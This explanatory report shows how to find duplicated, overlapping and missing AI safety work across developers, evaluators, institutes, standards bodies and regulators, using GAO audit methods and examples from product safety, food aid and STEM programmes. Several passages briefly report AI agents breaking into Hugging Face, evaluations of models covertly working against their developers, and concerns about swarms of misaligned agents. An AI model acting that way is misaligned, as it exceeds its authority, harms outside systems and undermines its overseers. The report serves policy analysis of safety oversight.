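# Finding duplicated and fragmented AI safety work across developers, standards bodies and regulators

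## Who does AI safety work, and what duplication means

AI safety work is the research, testing, rule-writing and reporting that aim to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Such harm can come from misuse, as when a criminal uses a model to break into a company's network, or from systems that act against their developers' intentions. Companies, government institutes, nonprofits, standards committees and regulators all do this work, often on the same risks, but they keep no common record of who does what. Two teams can therefore test the same model for the same danger without knowing of each other, while nobody looks at a different danger.

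### Five groups and their outputs

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They publish safety research, safety policies and incident reports, and they run evaluations, which test what a model can do, tends to do, or will do when a determined user pushes it. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry association, says in-house assessments usually have two stages, in which staff measure a model's dangerous capabilities and then assess the safeguards against them. The developer is the main user of the results. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), describes a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again before a company decides whether to release a model.

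Independent evaluators are outside organisations that test models or examine how a company manages their risks. They include the nonprofit METR, Apollo Research and the cybersecurity tester Irregular. They can score a single model or study several companies. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. An evaluation of a company rather than a model is usually called an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for outside assessment of safety and security practices. Developers use evaluators' findings to check their own work, and governments and the public use whatever is published.

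AI safety institutes, such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, found that the British, American and Japanese institutes had technical staff and a clear mandate for the safety of advanced systems, but no regulatory powers. They produce evaluations, research and guidance for developers, other parts of government and each other. According to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what UK AISI gets, and has stopped publishing its research. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

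Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write agreed procedures and specifications that developers follow, auditors need as a yardstick, and regulators can refer to in rules. AI companies want more of these standards. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on a White House meeting in December 2026, records that six companies stressed the importance of standards for auditing their internal safety controls.

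Regulators make or enforce binding rules and receive the reports those rules require. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The immediate users of this work are the companies that must comply, but the incident reports a regulator collects could be just as useful to an evaluator deciding what to test next.

These groups overlap. The EU AI Office regulates the AI market across the European Union, but Araujo and colleagues point out that it also has a safety unit, treats evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity and represents the EU at meetings of safety institutes. They also report a criticism that some of the institutes' work may repeat what standards bodies already do. The Frontier Model Forum fits more than one group too, since its members are developers but some of its output is guidance on how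 to assess models. Anyone comparing the work should therefore record activities and note which body does each one, because a list of institutions would put the EU AI Office under "regulator" and miss its testing.

### Fragmentation, overlap and duplication

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has standard terms for how the work of several bodies can coincide, defined in *Fragmentation, Overlap, and Duplication* (2015). Fragmentation means that more than one agency, or more than one office within an agency, works in the same broad area of national need and service delivery could be improved. Overlap means that agencies or programmes have similar goals, engage in similar activities to reach them, or target similar beneficiaries. Duplication, which is narrower, means that two or more agencies or programmes engage in the same activities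 or provide the same services for the same beneficiaries.

GAO wrote the definitions for federal programmes, but it notes that analysts can adapt the guide to compare public programmes with private ones. The terms are mostly easy to adapt to AI safety. "Agency" becomes any body in the five groups, and "national need" becomes an area of risk. "Beneficiary" is harder, because a model evaluation might serve a developer deciding on a release, a government preparing its cyber defences, or a member of the public deciding whether to trust the product. Identical tests for different beneficiaries do not meet the definition of duplication.

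Federal work on AI risk in the United States is a fair example of fragmentation. CAISI, in the Commerce Department, assesses models. The Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Trade Commission have their own responsibilities, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes a new task force that is to coordinate with all four and report to the president within 120 days. GAO's definition of fragmentation requires that several agencies are involved and that their work could be better organised. The administration's decision to create a coordinating body suggests that it thought the work could be. GAO applies the same test in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026), where it criticises the 13 agencies that fight consumer scams for having no government-wide strategy and not collaborating on data about how common scams are.

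UK AISI and Irregular ran overlapping hacking tests on OpenAI's models, which OpenAI described in August 2026 after incidents in both. UK AISI ran the models on a cyber range, a practice network for simulated attacks. It left internet access on so that the models could find their own tools, as a real attacker would, and turned off the filters that normally block hacking requests to measure the models' underlying ability. Irregular set "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver has to break into a system to find a hidden token. It meant to keep the exercises cut off from the internet, but a configuration error let the models reach it. The two sets of tests had a similar goal, but their conditions differed enough that neither result could replace the other.

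Suppose a developer gives a new model to the British and American institutes before release. If both run the same hacking problems with the same tools and time limits, and both report the score to the developer, the work is duplicated. If each institute also briefs its own ministers, the beneficiaries partly differ and the case is closer to overlap. Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*, a February 2025 announcement, raised the prospect that developers could test a model once and share the results with a network of institutes. It said the purposes of such institutes included avoiding "redundant work in each country".

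In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as outside testers, and cited o3 as an example of a model release for which it had reported their findings. Overlap is likely when five testers work for one developer, but to show duplication, an analyst would have to know which tasks each tester ran, on which version of the model and under what settings, and who received the results.

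GAO states that its definitions of fragmentation, overlap and duplication do not indicate what caused a situation or whether its effects are good or bad. It treats fragmentation and overlap as possible early signs of duplication, on a continuum with it. A second review of the same question can be very useful. When Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models in February 2026, METR (2026) reviewed it and concluded that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because a survey on model use had too small a sample and questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the overall level of risk. METR was checking Anthropic's reasoning, which the Frontier Model Forum calls confirmation and distinguishes from applying an independent method to the model. Someone sorting documents by title might still mistake the two for duplicates, because they cover the same subject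 at the same company and appeared a few months apart.

### How the same facts can show a gap

A gap is a risk that nobody covers, the reverse of duplication. An analyst finds gaps in the same list by looking for what is missing. The outside examinations that came to light in the second half of 2026 provide enough material to try this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out what four evaluators will do at OpenAI. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes a METR team that works inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, outsiders who have a desk at the company and access close to an employee's.

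| Examiner | Developer | What the examiner looks at | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | OpenAI | Hacking ability, with internet access on and filters off | OpenAI |
| Irregular | OpenAI | Hacking ability, in exercises meant to be offline | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | ITPro |
| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | ITPro |
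| Transluce | OpenAI | What OpenAI's own alignment evaluations miss | ITPro |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training, for debugging and alignment | ITPro |
| METR | Anthropic | Level of risk, incidents and company practices | Clubic |

All four of OpenAI's new agreements concern alignment, the question of whether a model does what its developers intend, so a search for overlap would start there. But the four jobs are less alike than they sound. Transluce examines OpenAI's tests, while Goodfire studies models as they train, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

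The table has no row about large groups of agents acting together, though they are a realistic concern. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026, and a legal commentary on Mondaq links that incident to a warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about swarms of misaligned agents. The row may be missing for a technical reason. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on evaluations, told NPR that widening the scope from a model to a system, and then to many agents, adds sources of variance to the result at each step. "It's a mess," she said. If she is right, a body could add the subject to its programme and still leave the risk largely uncovered, because its results would be hard to interpret.

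An empty place in a list suggests a gap in the work but doesn't prove one. METR's work on monitoring at OpenAI may well cover groups of agents, and other teams may be studying them without having announced it. Confidentiality makes this hard to check. METR appears twice in the table, but its team inside Anthropic works in isolation, and even METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team does. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes talks about going further by barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

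A gap in one organization's testing may not be a gap in testing overall. Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to UK AISI for testing before release, which Mondaq calls a first for a major model, so the British government had no pre-release results of its own. Whether any risk went unexamined depends on what Anthropic and other evaluators tested, so a list would need to include their work as well as UK AISI's to answer that.

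Cutting duplication can also open a gap. GAO gives the example of a small programme that exists to fill a gap in a larger one. The two appear to overlap, but closing the small one would reopen the gap. Something similar could happen among safety institutes. If UK AISI had dropped a line of testing because CAISI published results on the same subject, Britain would have had no results on that subject once CAISI decided to stop publishing.

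### Why the question became pressing in 2026

During 2026, more bodies gained a reason to examine the same few models. California's frontier AI law took effect in January, and Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, lists further state laws in New York, Illinois and Connecticut. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House had settled a voluntary framework for government testing by 4 August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the White House had not released the text. Amodei called for embedded evaluators on 12 September. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Anthropic announced the METR team on 15 October, and OpenAI's four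 agreements followed in November. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the accord's signatories agreed on 3 December to hire their auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

### The order of the task

The steps for finding duplicated work follow an order close to the one that GAO recommends to its own analysts. A team first decides which risk, bodies and period to cover. A small team could handle "tests of hacking ability before release, in 2026", but not all of "AI safety". The team then builds an inventory that records the same facts about every activity, and compares the entries to find fragmentation, overlap, duplication and gaps. Next, it judges which repetition is waste and which is protective redundancy, kept on purpose so that a second check can catch what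 the first one missed. It chooses a remedy only after making that judgement: leave the work alone, share results, coordinate, or merge. Whoever controls the budgets and mandates involved has to carry out the remedy, and across five groups and several countries that is seldom one person or even one government.

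## How government auditors look for duplication

In February 2010 Congress passed a law requiring GAO to report every year on federal programmes, offices and initiatives with duplicative goals or activities. After four annual reports, GAO described its method in the 2015 guide that also contains its definitions. One part of the guide is for analysts, including state auditors, congressional staff and outside researchers, and the other is for the members of Congress and agency heads who have to act on the analysts' findings. A team looking at AI safety work could follow the guide's four steps, but it would have less access than GAO because companies and foreign governments don't have to answer its questions.

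### The four steps

Analysts begin by identifying the programmes and working out how they relate to each other. GAO suggests searching by goal, beneficiary, service, agency in charge or budget. A review of help for homeless people would produce different lists if it started from programmes for homeless veterans rather than programmes that provide emergency housing. Definitions also affect the count, as when GAO counted 209 science-education programmes and a government committee counted 252 in reviews a year apart. In AI safety, a search by service for "hacking tests" would find both UK AISI and Irregular, while a search through government budgets could easily miss Irregular.

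After finding overlap, analysts ask whether one programme depends on another for its results and how changing one would affect the rest. Documents often don't settle this. Two programmes may have similar goals and target groups, for example, but no record of whether they serve the same people. In that case, GAO tells analysts to review the agency's files or interview staff and beneficiaries.

The second step is to list the possible effects of the overlap, good and bad. If any effect looks harmful, or the analysts can't tell whether it is, they test it. If nearly all the effects look good, they can keep the arrangement as it is and look only for cheaper ways to run it.

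In the third step, analysts assess the programmes' effects. They collect existing studies of how well the programmes work, check that each study's purpose, scope and design fit the question, and judge whether its methods are sound. If no usable study exists, they consider doing one. GAO calls such a study a "program evaluation", but this report uses "performance study" to avoid confusion with evaluations of AI models. A performance study can cover one programme, compare several, or assess a whole group and the links between its programmes. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report partly resembles a performance study, because METR judged whether the company's evidence was good enough to support its conclusion.

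In the fourth step, the analysts give policymakers options ranging from better coordination to closing a programme. They say who would have to carry out each option and which benefits it might eliminate.

### Why GAO checks its findings with the agencies

GAO tells analysts to confirm their findings with the agencies at the end of each of the first three steps, and suggests consulting them again about which options are feasible. After the first step, officials can correct the list of programmes. An analyst working from published records could easily include a programme that no longer runs. GAO found in March 2026 that the government's inventory of programmes included inactive ones.

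After the second step, officials can respond to what others said about their programmes. For example, people who use two similar services may say in a survey that the second is pointless, even though officials know a reason for it. After the third step, officials can comment on how the analysts interpreted the performance studies. Gaps in the data also show at this point where an agency needs to collect more.

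Agencies have an interest in the answer, and GAO acknowledges that long-standing programmes have entrenched constituencies. It therefore tells analysts to check with associations, academics and other experts as well. Analysts can also confirm information with an agency without needing it to agree with their conclusion. In AI safety, a developer could correct the record of which model an outside tester received without getting a veto over whether the test was worth running.

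### The audit questions, restated for AI safety

For the second step, GAO provides questions on implementation, outcomes and impact, and cost-effectiveness. A "yes" to any of them needs supporting evidence. The right-hand column below adapts these questions to AI safety work.

| Area | GAO's question, in brief | The question for AI safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | Do agencies work together to provide coordinated services? | Do developers, institutes and evaluators settle who will test what before a release? |
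| Implementation | Do related agencies have strategic agreements? | Have they signed agreements on access, secrecy and sharing of results? |
| Implementation | Are roles and responsibilities clear? | Does each body know which risks and models it has to cover? |
| Implementation | Do the programmes together cover everyone who might be eligible? | Do the tests together cover every serious risk and every frontier developer? |
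| Implementation | Was the overlap intended, and is it still justified? | Did someone decide to have a second test, and does the reason still hold? |
| Implementation | Does unintended overlap have good effects? | Has an accidental repeat caught something that the first test missed? |
| Outcomes | Do the programmes together help agencies meet their own and shared goals? | Has the work led anyone to fix a model, strengthen a safeguard or delay a release? |
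| Outcomes | Can agencies measure the "whole" effort? | Can anyone measure what all the work on one risk achieves? |
| Outcomes | Do related programmes complement each other? | Does one body's rule or test get in the way of another's? |
| Outcomes | Do eligible people receive the benefits? | Do the findings reach the people who could act on them? |
| Outcomes | Do people receive coordinated benefits, without duplicates? | Does a developer get findings it can combine, or the same finding several times? |
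| Cost-effectiveness | Is the collective effort economical and efficient? | Could the bodies get equal assurance with less staff time, computing power or access? |
| Cost-effectiveness | Does the current structure avoid reducing benefits? | Do repeated tests use up time that testers could spend on a neglected risk? |

An analyst can sometimes easily tell whether an overlap was intended. OpenAI clearly wanted a second look when it brought in Transluce. Intent is harder to establish for the American states' frontier AI laws. If several of them imposed the same reporting duty, the analyst would have to find out whether legislators wanted each state to receive its own report or hadn't considered what a company already files elsewhere.

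Measuring the whole effort is probably the hardest task in the table. Each evaluator knows its own results, but confidentiality can prevent anyone from combining them, as with METR's embedded team at Anthropic. The developer may be the only party that sees all the results, and it has a stake in the outcome.

The question about eligible people needs the most adjustment for AI safety work. A food programme can count the households that qualify and the households it reaches. A test of an AI model's hacking ability protects people who will never hear of it, so the analyst has to check instead whether the findings reached the engineers, officials or network defenders who could use them.

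### Eight agencies that oversee product safety

GAO's review of consumer product safety, which ran from July 2013 to November 2014, is a good example of the method. As in AI safety, several bodies examine the same product for different hazards, and new products keep appearing that don't quite fit any body's mandate. For *Consumer Product Safety Oversight* (2014), GAO analysts listed 33 federal bodies that might be involved, drawing on laws, five years of rule-making notices, earlier GAO reports, a list kept by the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), and the membership of interagency working groups.

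The analysts tested a questionnaire on two agencies, revised it and sent it to all 33 bodies in February 2014. They asked each body about its mission, its legal authority, the agencies it coordinated with, what made coordination difficult, and any fragmentation, overlap or duplication it knew of. Many of the questions were open-ended. All 33 bodies replied, and the analysts followed up on unclear answers by telephone and email.

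GAO counted an agency as having a direct role if it saw itself as an overseer of consumer product safety and did at least one of five things: made rules, set standards, enforced them, assessed risks or recalled products. Eight agencies qualified, another 12 had a supporting role, and 13 had none. Because agencies had to see themselves as overseers to qualify, GAO classed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory, as supporting even though it regulated the markings that distinguish toy guns from real ones. An inventory of AI safety work could miss activities in the same way if it relied on how organisations describe themselves.

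GAO used the answers to draw a network diagram of the eight agencies, which is reproduced in the guide. Each agency is shown as a ring, which is thicker the more agencies that agency works with. The line between two agencies is thicker the more kinds of arrangement they use, such as written memorandums, interagency agreements and working groups. The CPSC and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had links to all seven other agencies, while the housing department and the road-safety agency had links only to the CPSC and EPA.

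A line means that agencies reported some form of coordination, which may be minimal. A line connected the CPSC and the Coast Guard, but Coast Guard staff told GAO that they coordinated with the CPSC once or twice a year at most, and sometimes went years without doing so.

#### What several overseers added

Officials, a consumer group and an industry expert told GAO that having several agencies involved could make oversight more thorough. For portable generators, for example, the EPA assesses emissions and the CPSC looks at how people use them around the home. CPSC staff added that other agencies' risk assessments could serve as an extra check on their own. When defective imported drywall began giving off hydrogen sulfide in people's houses, the CPSC led a task force in which the EPA helped analyse the material, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention assessed the health effects, and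 customs officers helped trace the imports.

The agencies differed in their legal powers as well as their expertise. The agency that regulates the transport of hazardous materials can't recall a product once consumers have it, so it depends on agencies such as the CPSC that can. Merging the work of two such agencies without also transferring the powers would leave some hazards that no agency could act on.

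This testimony is weakened because much of it came from the agencies whose work was under review. The examples are specific enough to be convincing about what each agency contributes, but they don't show that eight is the right number of agencies.

#### Where the boundaries were unclear

The Coast Guard regulates recreational boats and the equipment that builders install on them. For equipment that owners add later, it had limited its recall work to inboard engines, outboard engines, stern drives and inflatable life jackets. The law defined boat equipment more broadly and excluded it from the CPSC's jurisdiction. Both agencies acknowledged to GAO that some products might fall outside both their jurisdictions. After accidents involving kite tubes, inflatable rafts that take off behind a power boat, the Coast Guard concluded that it had no jurisdiction over the tubes because people use them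 off the boat. According to Coast Guard staff, the CPSC was unsure whether it had jurisdiction either. It eventually decided that it did and conducted a recall.

Some companies had the opposite problem of answering to two agencies. Makers of a type of respirator for health workers had to get it certified by the workplace-safety institute and then cleared by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which required separate applications, fees and staff time. Another manufacturer had to sell one fruit and vegetable wash as two products, because the EPA regulated its use on whole produce and the FDA regulated its use on cut produce. The agencies solved that without a change in the law by putting the FDA's approval on the EPA label.

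GAO found no specific case of duplication in oversight, but it did find agencies buying the same data. The National Center for Health Statistics collects death certificates under contracts with states and localities. Those contracts limit how it can share the written accounts of how people died, which can identify the deceased. The CPSC needs the accounts to spot deadly products, so it buys them from the states itself. The contracts would have to change before the two agencies could share the accounts, which an auditor who saw only the two sets of invoices could miss. The contracts also restrict the data to statistics and research, which would be a problem for an agency that enforces rules.

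#### What happened afterwards

GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Oversight* (2014) made three proposals, two of which took effect. In May 2015, six months after publication, the Coast Guard and the CPSC signed a procedure for handling possible defects in boat equipment. Whichever agency hears of a defect decides whether the item is its responsibility, and contacts the other if it isn't or might not be. Moving the toy-gun rules from NIST to the CPSC required an act of Congress, so it took until August 2022, although both agencies had supported the idea in 2014. The third and most ambitious proposal was a formal mechanism to coordinate all the product-safety agencies, but as of March 2024 GAO had identified no legislation to create one.

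### Food assistance, where the performance data were missing

The third step depends on research into whether the programmes work. GAO's 2010 review, *Domestic Food Assistance*, examined 18 federal programmes that had cost more than $62.5 billion in fiscal year 2008. Research linked seven of them to good outcomes, such as better nutrition in low-income households. GAO said little was known about the other 11 because researchers had not studied them well.

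GAO could still describe how the system was organised. No single programme was meant to meet all of a household's nutritional needs, so families could combine several, and a family that applied to one might be referred to another. But GAO also recorded that most programmes had their own, often complex, administrative procedures, and that governments and local organisations spent staff time running programmes separately even when they gave comparable benefits to similar groups. GAO listed no positive effects under cost-effectiveness.

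Those findings show that the programmes overlapped and that the overlap probably wasted some administrative effort. But they aren't enough for a policymaker to decide which of the 11 programmes to merge or close, because nobody could say what the recipients would lose. GAO's recommendation was therefore cautious. It later told Congress that it had asked the Department of Agriculture to identify and develop ways of dealing with the inefficiencies and reducing overlap among the smaller programmes.

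Three years later, the extent of any overlap was still unknown, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog Warns of Potential Waste in Food Aid* (2013). The department said it lacked the resources to assess it. Its Food and Nutrition Service argued that the variety of programmes reflected Congress's recognition that people have different needs, and was not evidence of overlap or duplication. The service nevertheless agreed to plan a study of its 15 programmes, which had a combined budget of $114 billion in fiscal 2012.

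The agency may have been right that the needs differed, but Congress's intentions don't show whether a programme meets a need or whether another programme already does. Without performance data, no one can make a good case for closing a useless programme or keeping a useful one.

AI safety work could easily end up in the same position. An analyst who finds two institutes testing the same model's hacking ability can't tell from the scores alone which test to keep. The analyst also needs to know what each test found that the other didn't, and what the developer changed as a result. Evaluators would have to start recording those facts now for anyone to compare their work in a few years.

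### GAO's results, and what they can't show

By March 2026, GAO had made 2,148 proposals in its duplication and cost-savings work since 2011, and Congress and the agencies had fully or partly addressed 1,662 of them, or 77 percent. GAO calls its proposals to Congress "matters" and its proposals to agencies "recommendations".

| Status in March 2026 | Matters for Congress | Recommendations to agencies | Total |
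|---|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 63 (43%) | 1,475 (74%) | 1,538 (72%) |
| Partly addressed | 10 (7%) | 114 (6%) | 124 (6%) |
| Not addressed | 72 (50%) | 414 (21%) | 486 (23%) |
| Total | 145 | 2,003 | 2,148 |

GAO estimates the resulting financial benefits at about $774.3 billion, including $49.3 billion added in its 2026 report. It calls these estimates rough because they combine figures from many sources that cover different periods and use different assumptions.

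The total is a poor measure of the value of removing duplication because it includes cost savings and extra revenue of every kind. Of the 38 new topic areas in the 2026 report, 21 are about such savings and revenue. The biggest item among GAO's examples is $169.8 billion from tighter spending limits on state experiments with Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. That is more than a fifth of the total, and it did not come from removing duplication. GAO credits $3.8 billion to an agreement that did address duplication, in which the Missile Defense Agency left the development of operational satellite constellations to the Space Development Agency in August 2022.

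GAO's percentages leave out 165 proposals that it closed because circumstances had made them irrelevant. Including them lowers the share that Congress and the agencies fully or partly addressed from 77 to 72 percent. GAO also counts every proposal equally, whether it is for a new memorandum or a new national programme.

Agencies may be more willing than Congress to cooperate, but the gap between 43 and 74 percent could also reflect the different kinds of request each received. A matter for Congress usually needs a bill to pass both chambers, while an agency can often carry out a recommendation by changing its own guidance. Similarly, in the product-safety review, the agreement between two agencies took six months and the statute took nearly eight years. For AI safety, this is some reason to look first for changes that the bodies can make under their existing mandates.

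"Implemented" also doesn't mean that a change worked. The boat-equipment procedure has that status because the agencies signed it, which doesn't show whether fewer dangerous products have slipped through since. GAO's financial estimates can miss safety benefits too, because a budget has no line for a disaster that a second check would have prevented. An agency could remove that check and record only a saving.

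### What GAO has examined in AI

None of the 38 new topic areas in GAO's 2026 annual report is AI safety, and the only one with AI in its title is about the tax service's use of AI. But one of GAO's open recommendations would apply fairly directly to AI safety research. GAO wants the Department of Homeland Security to check proposed projects at its research centres for unnecessary overlap, document the results, and circulate an updated list of research and development at least quarterly.

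GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) reviewed 13 AI purchases at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing. Analysts read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed the officials involved. The White House budget office had told agencies to share what they learned from buying AI through an online repository. None of the four agencies was systematically collecting those lessons, and officials explained that their agencies' policies didn't require them to.

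The sample was too small and selective to represent the whole government, and buying AI differs from testing frontier models for dangerous abilities. But the two overlap when a buyer has to decide what tests to require. GAO lists testing requirements and data rights among the contract terms that agencies could learn about from one another. An agency can reuse another's good set of tests for a supplier's system only if somebody writes them down. GAO recommended that all four agencies change their policies to require this, and they agreed.

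## Building an inventory of safety work

Before a team collects anything, it has to decide what counts as one entry. Two attempts to count American education programmes show how much this decision matters.

### Two counts of the same programmes

Both attempts covered federal support for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) in fiscal year 2010. GAO's *Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education* (2012) lists 209 programmes in 13 agencies. The National Science and Technology Council's *The Federal Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Education Portfolio* (2011), produced by a White House committee made up of the agencies, lists 252 in 11 agencies. The two groups knew of each other's work and tried to keep their surveys similar to save the agencies' time, but still used different units.

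| | GAO | National Science and Technology Council |
|---|---|---|
| One entry | A programme with STEM education as a primary objective | An "investment", a unit that the agencies defined together |
| Smallest budget | $15,000 | $300,000 |
| Entries | 209 | 252 |
| Health department's entries | 46 | 36 |
| NASA's entries | 46 at most | 62 |
| Primary objectives per entry | One or more | One |
| Entries that overlapped with another | 83 percent | 129 of the 139 that it compared |

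The committee reached the higher number even though it set a minimum budget for items on its detailed list and left out 169 small or irregularly funded ones, worth $92 million in all. But it divided programmes more finely. The 2007 inventory had listed four programmes at NASA, where the committee found 62 investments. For the health department, the committee's count was the lower one, so the two lists differ more than their totals suggest.

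The committee's list covers work by the same 13 agencies that GAO counted. Eleven of them sat on the committee, and the other two are the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Homeland Security.

The Congressional Research Service's *Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics (STEM) Education*, a January 2014 guide for legislators, compares these two inventories with two older ones. The four counts range from 105 to 252 programmes, but the estimates of annual spending range only from $2.8 billion to $3.4 billion. The guide attributes the differences to the lack of a common definition, the difficulty of separating education from the research programmes that contain it, and agencies' self-reporting. Readers would likewise learn little about the amount of AI safety work from a headline such as "200 AI safety projects" unless they knew how the compilers had divided the work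 into projects.

The questions on the form also affect how much overlap an inventory can reveal. The committee allowed only one primary objective per investment. Better teaching was the primary objective of 24 investments and a secondary objective of another 101, so an analyst looking for overlap in teacher training would have missed four-fifths of the candidates by searching primary objectives alone.

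### What to count in AI safety

Analysts listing AI safety work could count projects, teams, budget lines, published papers or legal duties. Counting projects works well for research, which usually has a question and an end date, but less well for ongoing arrangements. For example, METR's team inside Anthropic examines the level of risk, incidents and company practices, which one analyst might count as one project and another as three. Counting teams would avoid this disagreement, but a single entry for the METR team wouldn't show which of its three subjects another evaluator also covers.

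Budget lines show what work costs, which matters when someone proposes merging it with other work. But companies seldom publish what they spend on one kind of test, and government accounts leave out work that someone else pays for. The STEM committee omitted the Smithsonian Institution's many education activities partly because trust funds, not federal appropriations, paid for them.

Papers are public, dated and easy to search, so researchers who map the field often start with them. But a list of papers leaves out tests that nobody wrote up, and a project that produced five papers can look like five projects. Legal duties are the natural unit for comparing laws, but they show only what a company must do. A developer might satisfy the duties of three states with one test, and a list of duties would make it look like three.

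The best unit for finding repeated work is probably an activity, meaning one kind of work that one body, or several bodies jointly, does on one risk with one method. UK AISI's hacking tests on OpenAI's models would be one activity and Irregular's would be another. If UK AISI also tested whether those models could help someone make a biological weapon, that would be a separate activity, because another evaluator could repeat one test without repeating the other. Each entry can still name the related project, team, papers and legal duties, so that analysts can count by those when they need to.

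### What to record about each activity

GAO suggests recording a programme's history, budget, agency, structure, purpose, activities, beneficiaries and eligibility rules, along with the congressional committees responsible for it. Most of these facts are useful for AI safety too, but an analyst also needs to know which model a body tested and how, because the same score can mean different things with safeguards on and off. The template below has ten fields, and its right-hand column is a draft entry for UK AISI's hacking tests, based only on public accounts.

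| Field | What to record | Draft entry |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Who does the work, including partners and contractors | UK AISI |
| Risk addressed | The main harm, then any others | Criminals or hostile states using a model to break into networks |
| Activity | What the body does, in plain verbs | Measures how well models carry out simulated attacks |
| Model or system covered | Name, version, tools and safeguards | OpenAI models with internet access on and filters off; ask for the versions |
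| Method | Enough detail to compare it with another test | A practice network on which models find their own tools; ask for the tasks and time limits |
| Output | A score, report, tool, standard or rule | Ask UK AISI |
| User of the output | The people who decide something with it | Probably OpenAI and the British government; ask which teams |
| Budget | Money, staff time and computing power | Ask; the whole institute receives roughly $80 million a year |
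| Legal basis | A law, contract or voluntary agreement | Probably an agreement with OpenAI, since UK AISI has no regulatory powers |
| What the body shares, and with whom | Each item, its recipient and any restrictions | Ask UK AISI and OpenAI separately |

Much of the draft consists of questions, which is normal at this stage. The analyst should write "unknown" where a fact is missing and "none" where the body has confirmed it has nothing to record. Otherwise, an empty budget field could mean the work costs nothing, its cost is secret, or nobody asked. Each record also needs its sources and the date somebody last checked it.

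Even people who know the work well make mistakes on such forms. After the agencies submitted their STEM entries, White House staff reviewed them with each agency and changed about 20 percent, mostly because someone had misread a question. An AI safety team should expect at least as many errors, since its respondents come from different countries and professions. It could test the form on one developer, one institute and one regulator before sending it to everyone.

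### How the last field becomes a data map

A data map is a diagram or table of which body holds which information and passes it to whom. Each item in the template's last field becomes an arrow on the map, running from the holder to the recipient. The arrangements that METR, California and CAISI have made public would supply these rows:

| Holder | What passes | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Access to internal models for a study in early 2026 | METR |
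| METR | The resulting *Frontier Risk Report* | The public |
| Anthropic | Access close to an employee's | METR's embedded team |
| METR's embedded team | Nothing about its work at Anthropic | Other METR staff |
| Large developers | Reports of critical incidents | California |
| CAISI | No research, since it stopped publishing | The public |

METR has to appear on this map twice, because a single circle would suggest that what the embedded team learns at Anthropic can inform METR's work at OpenAI.

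The map can show where information stops being passed on. For example, California receives incident reports, so the analyst would ask whether any evaluator sees them. The map can also show two bodies collecting the same information from the same source with no arrow between them. GAO's product-safety review found this pattern in the purchase of death certificates, because the contracts restricted sharing. The map should therefore note restrictions, including confidentiality agreements, beside each arrow.

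When the map shows one organization sharing work with another, both should confirm it. A developer may believe it has shared a result because it sent a summary, while the institute that received the summary is waiting for the data. If the content is secret, the organizations may still be willing to confirm that a report exists and who holds it, which is enough for the map.

### Comparing the records

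The number of possible comparisons grows much faster than the list. A list of *n* records contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 200 records make 19,900 pairs. At five minutes a pair, one person working 40 hours a week would need about 41 weeks. If the analysts first sort the records into ten risk groups of 20 and compare records only within each group, there are 190 pairs per group, or 1,900 in total, which would take the same person about four weeks.

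After sorting, the analysts never look at the other 18,000 pairs, some of which may be duplicates. One institute might file a test of autonomous hacking under "misuse" and another might file a near-identical test under "loss of control". Sorting the list a second time by model or method would catch some of these cases with modest extra work. The groups also need to be similar in size. If 110 of the 200 records concern one popular risk and the other nine groups have ten each, 6,400 pairs remain to be compared, and the analysts should split the big group.

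Software can do the first pass. The STEM committee compared 139 investments on four fields: primary objective, audience, products or services, and subject. It excluded the other 113 because they trained people for the needs of particular agencies. Seven of the 139 had the same answers as at least one other, and they fell into three sets:

- NASA and the Commerce Department had each listed GLOBE, an environmental education programme that they fund jointly.
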